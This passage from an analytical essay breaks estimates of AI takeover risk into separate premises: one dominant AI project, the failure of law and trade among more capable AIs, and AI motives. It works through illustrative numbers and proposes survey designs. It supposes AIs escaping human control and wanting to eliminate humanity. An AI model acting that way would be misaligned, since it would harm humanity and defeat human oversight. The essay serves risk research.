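The same arithmetic can also produce a very high estimate. One worried participant in the paired study wrote that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things have to go right for people to survive. If survival requires six independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, people have only a 26% chance of surviving. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a similar argument, finding no grounds for more than 90% confidence that AI progress will go at a pace people can survive. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which side has to list the conditions its predicted outcome requires.

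In *My AI Opinions*, published in Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs people could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before then. He doesn't lower the 20% to 12% by multiplying it by the 60% chance of no pause, partly because a pause might only delay the danger, and partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer.

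An example with invented numbers shows how much the second reason matters. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the safer one, the chance of a pause is 60% and the risk without one is 5%. In the more dangerous one, the chance of a pause is 20% and the risk without one is 35%. The average chance of a pause is still 40%, and the average risk without one is still 20%. Even if a pause removed all the risk, the total would fall only to 15%, because the pause would usually happen in the safer world, where there was less risk to remove.

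### Two routes to disaster

Collective takeover adds a second route to disaster, which Hanson's figure leaves out. The total is then

P(disaster) = P(one dominant project) × P(disaster, given that) + P(no dominant project) × P(law and trade fail, given that) × P(disaster, given that they fail)

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any survey. Suppose there is a 2% chance of one dominant project, and a 50% chance of disaster if there is one. This adds 1 percentage point to the overall risk. In the other 98% of cases, suppose law and trade have a 10% chance of failing, and failure leads to disaster half the time. This adds 4.9 points, so the total chance of disaster is 5.9%.

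| Change | One dominant project | No dominant project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| A dominant project is impossible | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| A dominant project is twice as likely (4%) | 2.0% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Law and trade are half as likely to fail (5%) | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Law and trade are twice as likely to fail (20%) | 1.0% | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| Disaster is half as likely on both routes (25%) | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
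| Disaster is certain on both routes (100%) | 2.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% |

Proving that no project could dominate would lower the total by less than one percentage point. Halving the chance that law and trade fail would lower it by almost two and a half points. Halving the chance of disaster once nothing restrains the AIs would lower it slightly more, because that chance applies to both routes. It also depends heavily on what the AIs want, so an argument that sets motives aside omits the premise that affects the total most in this example.

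The ranking depends on the starting numbers. One extra percentage point affects the total almost equally in either case, adding 0.45 points if it goes to the chance of a dominant project and 0.49 if it goes to the chance that law and trade fail. The second premise matters more here because its chance of failing starts at 10% rather than 2%, so the same proportional change moves the total further. Someone who agrees with Erdil that a software explosion within three years has a 10–20% chance might reasonably put the chance of a dominant project well above 2%. If it were 20%, the total would be 14%, and 10 points of that would come from a dominant project.

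Even if a dominant project were impossible, a sceptic who puts the total risk of disaster below 1% would need to be more than 98% sure that law and trade would hold among AIs more capable than people. This assumes that half of the failures of law and trade would lead to disaster.

### How to measure what each premise contributes

Most published estimates are a single number, so readers can't tell which premises produced it. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people for each of the four probabilities in the formula, stating the conditions and using one definition of disaster and one deadline throughout. They could then calculate a total from each person's answers and compare it with the total that person gave directly. A large difference would mean that the person had another route to disaster in mind or had not thought the parts through.

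Karger and colleagues did something similar for growth. They asked people for the probability of each scenario and the growth they expected in it, checked the answers against the overall forecasts, and contacted those whose numbers were inconsistent. This let them separate disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its effects. A survey about catastrophe could use the same design.

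Researchers could then swap one group's answers for another's. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance that one project becomes dominant, a 2% chance that law and trade fail if none does, and a 10% chance of disaster if either happens. The total risk is 0.3%. A worried person who answers 20%, 50% and 50% gets 30%. If the sceptic adopts only the worried person's figure for a dominant project, the total rises to 2.2%. Changing only the figure for law and trade raises it to about 5%, and changing only the figure for disaster raises it to 1.5%. No single change closes even a fifth of the gap, because most of the gap arises when the higher figures are multiplied together. How much a premise seems to contribute therefore depends on which others have already changed, so researchers would need to try the changes in every order and average the results.

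The paired study can't provide these figures. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how each event would change a participant's estimate, but not how several together would. With 11 people on each side, they also couldn't reliably tell most of the questions apart.

Alexander comes closer to estimating the parts separately on Astral Codex Ten. He gives probabilities for how soon AI will match people at most office work, how long people could still stop it after that, and what it would want, and he invites readers to fill in their own. But he doesn't include a probability for one project outgrowing the rest, and he allows that people might lose control because AIs run enough of the economy or government. His 20% estimate could therefore stay the same whether or not Hanson is right about foom.
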